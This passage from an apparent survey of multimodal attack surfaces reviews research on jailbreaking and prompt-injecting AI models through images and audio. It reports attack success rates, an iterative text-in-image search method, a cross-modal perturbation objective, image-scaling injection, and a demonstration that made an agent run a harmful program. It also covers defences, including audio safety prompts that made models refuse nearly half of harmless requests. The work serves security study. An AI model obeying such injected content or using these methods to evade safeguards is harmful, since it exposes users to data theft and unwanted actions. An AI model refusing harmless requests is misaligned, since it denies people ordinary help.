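Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), who are not the AudioHijack team, set a much harder test in *Repeat-After-Me*. The user asks a specific question about a scanned document, and the attacker controls only the image. In one version, the attacker tries to make the model call a particular tool, and an attempt counts only if the tool's name and every detail of the call are exactly right. The table shows percentage success rates for this test on three commercial models.

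| Method | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gradient-based transfer attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CoTTA | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Plain written instructions | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Adaptive written text | 47 | 47 | 85 |

For one of the two attacks in the top row, the researchers computed images on three open models at once and set no limit on the changes, but the attack never worked. CoTTA is harder to classify because it also computes a perturbation, but aims to give the image the same features as a picture of the written instruction. This resembles how misperception attacks work, which may be why CoTTA had some success on one model.

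Plain written instructions did poorly even though all three models read well, which shows that this attack needs more than good reading. The researchers suggest that models may treat words in a picture as part of the document and give them less authority than the user's request.

Their method uses text in the image to specify how the reply should begin, rather than to set a new task, so the model can comply and still answer the user. A second language model then repeatedly rewrites the text based on the target's replies, for up to 1,600 attempts per image. Without this search, the method succeeded only 4% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5, and the search accounted for nearly all of the rise to 47%. When the goal was to reveal private information about the user, the full method succeeded at least 90% of the time on all three models, while no earlier method exceeded 1%.

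Images containing text prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 also worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A likely reason is that every model that can read the text interprets it in much the same way.

People can read the text too, which is a drawback for an attacker. When the researchers made the text almost match the page, the attack's success rate fell to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but stayed at 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Visible text can alert a user who looks at the picture, but an agent may open many images that its owner never sees.

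No defence tested worked well on all three models. The most consistent one extracted the text from the image, labelled it as untrusted and gave it to the model. This cut the attack success rate to 21% on GPT-5.5, 6% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test images were prepared against undefended models, so an attacker who knew about the defence would probably do better.

### Demonstrations on deployed products

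Chen, Tsai and colleagues also tested their method on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to a group chat. In a simulation of the agent, text messages alone never got GPT-5.5 to make the attacker's tool call, but they worked 32% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image raised the success rate to 90% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then used one image and one message to make a real installation run a harmful program.

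Written instructions can also be hidden in images that look harmless at full size but reveal the text when software shrinks them for the model. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrates this on several deployed products. The security company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model will see. It considers the strongest defence to be designing systems so that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

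## Does every added input type enlarge the attack surface?

Qi and colleagues tested only images, but they expected similar attacks to work through sound, heat maps, depth maps and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Every added input type is a new entry point, but a stronger claim is that each new modality also makes a model easier to attack. The case for it has four premises:

1. A new modality adds inputs that an attacker can set.
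2. These inputs are easier than text to search for a working attack.
3. Existing safeguards do not cover them.
4. Input types interact, so a combination can succeed where each would fail alone.

### Counting the possible inputs

Qi and colleagues calculate that a small colour image can take about 10^362,507 forms, while 32 words, which fill the same space in MiniGPT-4's input, can form only 10^128 texts. The first figure is 256^150,528, because the image has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels.

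The image has vastly more possible versions than the 32-word text, but this is weak evidence that image inputs make a model more vulnerable. The difference depends on limiting the text to 32 words. A text of about 90,600 words has as many possible versions as the image, and many current models accept texts that long. The count also doesn't reflect what the model does with its input. A model that reduced every picture to its average brightness would accept just as many images, but an attacker could control only one number. Vulnerability depends on whether harmful inputs exist and how much work it takes to find one.

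Whether an input type enlarges the attack surface also depends on who can reach it. A sensor that no attacker can reach does not enlarge it. Anyone can upload a photograph to a public chatbot or put one on a web page that an assistant will open, but an attacker has to get near a delivery robot to attack it through its lidar.

### Searching images that the model reads as tokens

Attackers can usually search for adversarial images more easily than for adversarial text, as in Qi and colleagues' comparison, because they can follow a gradient when changing an image. Rounding images to discrete tokens should remove this advantage.

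In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) tested jailbreak images on Chameleon, an open model that turns each image into 1,024 tokens. They trained a small network to approximate the rounding step in this conversion smoothly, so that gradients could pass through it. They computed one image using a few harmful requests and tried it with 80 others. It succeeded on 72.5% of them, compared with 2.5% without an attack and 50% for the best computed text.

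The 72.5% figure appears to depend on leaving the approximation in place during the test. In a related experiment, the researchers computed a separate image for each request and then restored the normal rounding step. With the kind of approximation used for the 72.5% result, the success rate fell from 70% to zero. With another kind, which predicts tokens instead of vectors, it fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. Computed text, which needs no approximation, succeeded on 63.8% of the requests.

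On the unmodified model, text attacks worked better than image attacks, although the image search took a little over a third of the computation of the text search, by the team's estimate. Rounding can remove much of the advantage image attacks have over text attacks, but it doesn't protect a model from image attacks.

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for sound. Continuous vectors give attackers more room, but discrete tokens may lose sounds that a safeguard needs.

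### Safeguards against spoken attacks

An attacker can also search for audio jailbreaks by trial and error, without gradients. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort these jailbreaks into four layers, according to whether they change the meaning of the speech, the speaking style, the audio signal or the model's internal vectors. They tested the first three on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech.

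For speaking style and signal, they made 20 versions of each recording and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. They also tested two defences. VoiceShield is a classifier that screens recordings before they reach the model, and the defensive prompt is a set of written safety instructions. The table shows attack success rates as percentages, except for the last row, which shows the percentage of harmless requests refused.

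| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Openly worded jailbreak | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request inside a story or role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| 20 speaking styles | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 changes to the signal | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

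VoiceShield stopped nearly all the openly worded jailbreaks but hardly any of the attacks that varied speaking style. The speaking-style attacks succeeded partly because they had 20 attempts instead of one, but attacks that changed the signal also had 20 attempts and succeeded half as often. Some of the difference may come from language rather than voice, since the speaking styles included translations.

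The defensive prompt kept the success rate of every attack below 10%, but the models then refused almost half of the harmless requests. Those requests cover topics similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Liu and colleagues' detector for overlapping speech had a similar problem in meetings.

### The same request in different forms

In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including text, images, video, speech and combinations of these. They scored only the cases in which the model understood the input, because a model that can't read a picture may look safe by accident. They also gave one open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, extra safety training and tested it again. The table shows how often this model gave harmful answers, in per cent.

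| Form of the request | Original model | After training on text | After training on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15.6 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Written words in a picture, with text | 62.3 | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| Speech, with text | 49.8 | 26.8 | 16.9 |
| Picture, speech and text | 61.3 | 40.1 | 25.2 |

The original model's safeguards clearly worked less well on inputs other than text. But training on text alone cut the success rate of spoken requests by almost half, and training on images and text cut it by two thirds, although neither dataset contained audio.

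Separate safety filters can generalise to new input types too. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learned from three input types and could also recognise harmful content in a fourth. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that many existing filters can't process video or sound, so part of the gap exists because developers haven't built that ability into them.

Other comparisons differ on which input type is most vulnerable. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) report that attacks through sound or images succeeded 74% of the time on models that never complied with harmful requests in text. But in *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time when the text stated the harmful intent and 32.3% when the image conveyed it. *Beyond Text* used techniques that disguise a request, which may explain much of the difference.

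### Why safeguards and weaknesses carry over together

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, offer an explanation. If a model represents the spoken and written versions of a request in nearly the same way, it should respond to both in nearly the same way. They prove that

|P(harmful answer to speech) − P(harmful answer to text)| ≤ √(D/2),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of internal representations differ. For one jailbreak method on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they estimated D at about 0.02, which limits the gap to 0.1. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech. Once D reaches 2, the limit is 1 and rules nothing out.

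The same reasoning applies to refusals. Across five models, plain harmful requests averaged only 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. A modality that a model treats like text therefore has both the safeguards and the weaknesses of text. This result is less reassuring for computed perturbations, which can give a recording a very different representation from that of the words a listener hears.

### Safeguards against altered images

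Rando and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to disrupt its internal representations when they start to lead to a harmful answer. The training used only text, but it also protected the model against image attacks. When the researchers computed a new image for each request on the protected model, at most 3.8% of the images succeeded, down from about 70%. Computed text still succeeded 10% of the time. However, the method often made the model produce gibberish, so some of the protection may have come from breaking the model.

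Another approach is to clean the image first. Qi and colleagues added random noise to attacked images, then used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to reconstruct a clean picture. They tried 12 combinations of perturbation limit and noise level. In nine, MiniGPT-4's rate of toxic output was below its usual 34.8% or at most five percentage points above it. In the other three, all with smaller perturbations, it stayed between 48% and 50%.

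An attacker who knows that a diffusion model cleans incoming images may be able to compute an image that survives the cleaning. The cleaning is also not designed to remove written instructions, which the diffusion model may preserve as part of the picture. Other defences guarantee safety only for small changes, but a user attempting a jailbreak does not need to hide the changes and can therefore make larger ones.

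Injections were easier to detect in images than in text in the tests reported in *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026). The detectors were general-purpose models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, given instructions and four worked examples. The best accuracy was 99.3% on images and 90.9% on text, and the best detector caught 499 of 500 web pages with hidden perturbations.

The image test was probably too easy, though. Its harmless pictures included 1,000 photographs of yoga poses, which look nothing like a web page carrying an attack. The instructions for checking web pages also described the visual traces that this attack tends to leave. Li and Li did not test sound.

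Published safety scores for image inputs can look better still. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a third-party table, lists scores from 96.8 to 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning model across six kinds of harmful content. But a fixed test doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying. In the *PHANTOM* tests, attacks that put text in images often succeeded against later closed models.

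### When one input changes the meaning of another

A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be harmful together, as Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) note in *VLSU*. For example, "How do I get past this?" is an innocent question when the picture shows a maze, but not when it shows a neighbour's burglar alarm. A filter that checks the picture and the sentence separately could miss the problem. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, from 3 for text and images to 15 once sound and video are added, because n input types can appear in 2ⁿ − 1 combinations.

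Combining input types weakens some models much more than others. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers 6.8% of the time with one input type, 19.8% with two and 27.5% with sound, vision and text combined. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%. On the original MiniCPM-o, adding speech to a picture and text made no real difference. But in Chen, Tsai and colleagues' simulated group chat, adding an image made text injections far more successful.

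Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to change how a model reads the user's text by altering only the image. Their attack, CrossMPI, starts with the user's question q and image x, and a different question q* and image x* that the attacker chooses. Leaving out a term that keeps the changes smooth, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

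−log p(y* | q, x + δ) + α ‖H(q, x + δ) − H(q*, x*)‖²,

where y* is the attacker's chosen answer, H stands for the vectors in the model's middle layers and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term makes the model's internal state resemble the one that the attacker's question and image would produce.

The reported 66.4% success rate in a black-box setting is an average of 18 tests, on six open models with three image collections each. Five of the models are older designs (InstructBLIP, BLIP-2, BLIVA and two versions of MiniGPT-4). On the newest, Qwen2.5-VL, success rates for the three collections were only 12.8%, 20.6% and 29.4%. The tests included no closed models, and each figure comes from whichever stand-in model worked best against that target. The attacker also has to know the user's question in advance, which someone posting a picture online usually wouldn't.

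It's also unclear whether the image changed how the models read the question. The attacker's questions called for the name of an animal or object, such as a sheep, and a model that mistook the picture for a sheep might give the same answer. The researchers attribute the attack's success to the middle layers, where the model combines image and text, but targeting other layers worked almost as well. On one version of MiniGPT-4, the success rate was 90.2% with middle layers, 89.2% with early ones and 87.3% with final ones.

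### If text attacks already work

An attacker who can send text may have little use for images or audio. In a comparison by Chen, Yu and colleagues, three text jailbreaks averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 for harmfulness, while the best attacks designed for audio averaged 0.62. An attacker who has the model's weights needs an image even less. Rando and colleagues got harmful answers from Chameleon to 81.3% of requests by removing the internal signal that leads the model to refuse.

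Cost is a useful way to judge this objection. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. Suppose breaking a model costs $100 through text and $300 through images. Adding image input doesn't help an attacker who can use either, because the cheapest attack still costs $100.

But some attackers control only an image or a sound. The car seller can alter the photograph but can't type into the buyer's chat, so the attack, which costs $300, is possible only because the model accepts images.

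The same applies to products that accept only speech, where attackers can still use jailbreaks developed in text. Chen, Yu and colleagues took text jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen3-Omni, converted them to speech and tried them on four other models. The most successful method had an average harmfulness score of 0.71, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for two methods designed for attackers with access only to audio.

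A larger attack surface doesn't always mean a larger risk. Letting an email agent read images may add little risk if strangers can already send it text and its text filters are weak. The same feature adds much more risk to an assistant that previously took input only from its owner, especially if it can spend the owner's money.
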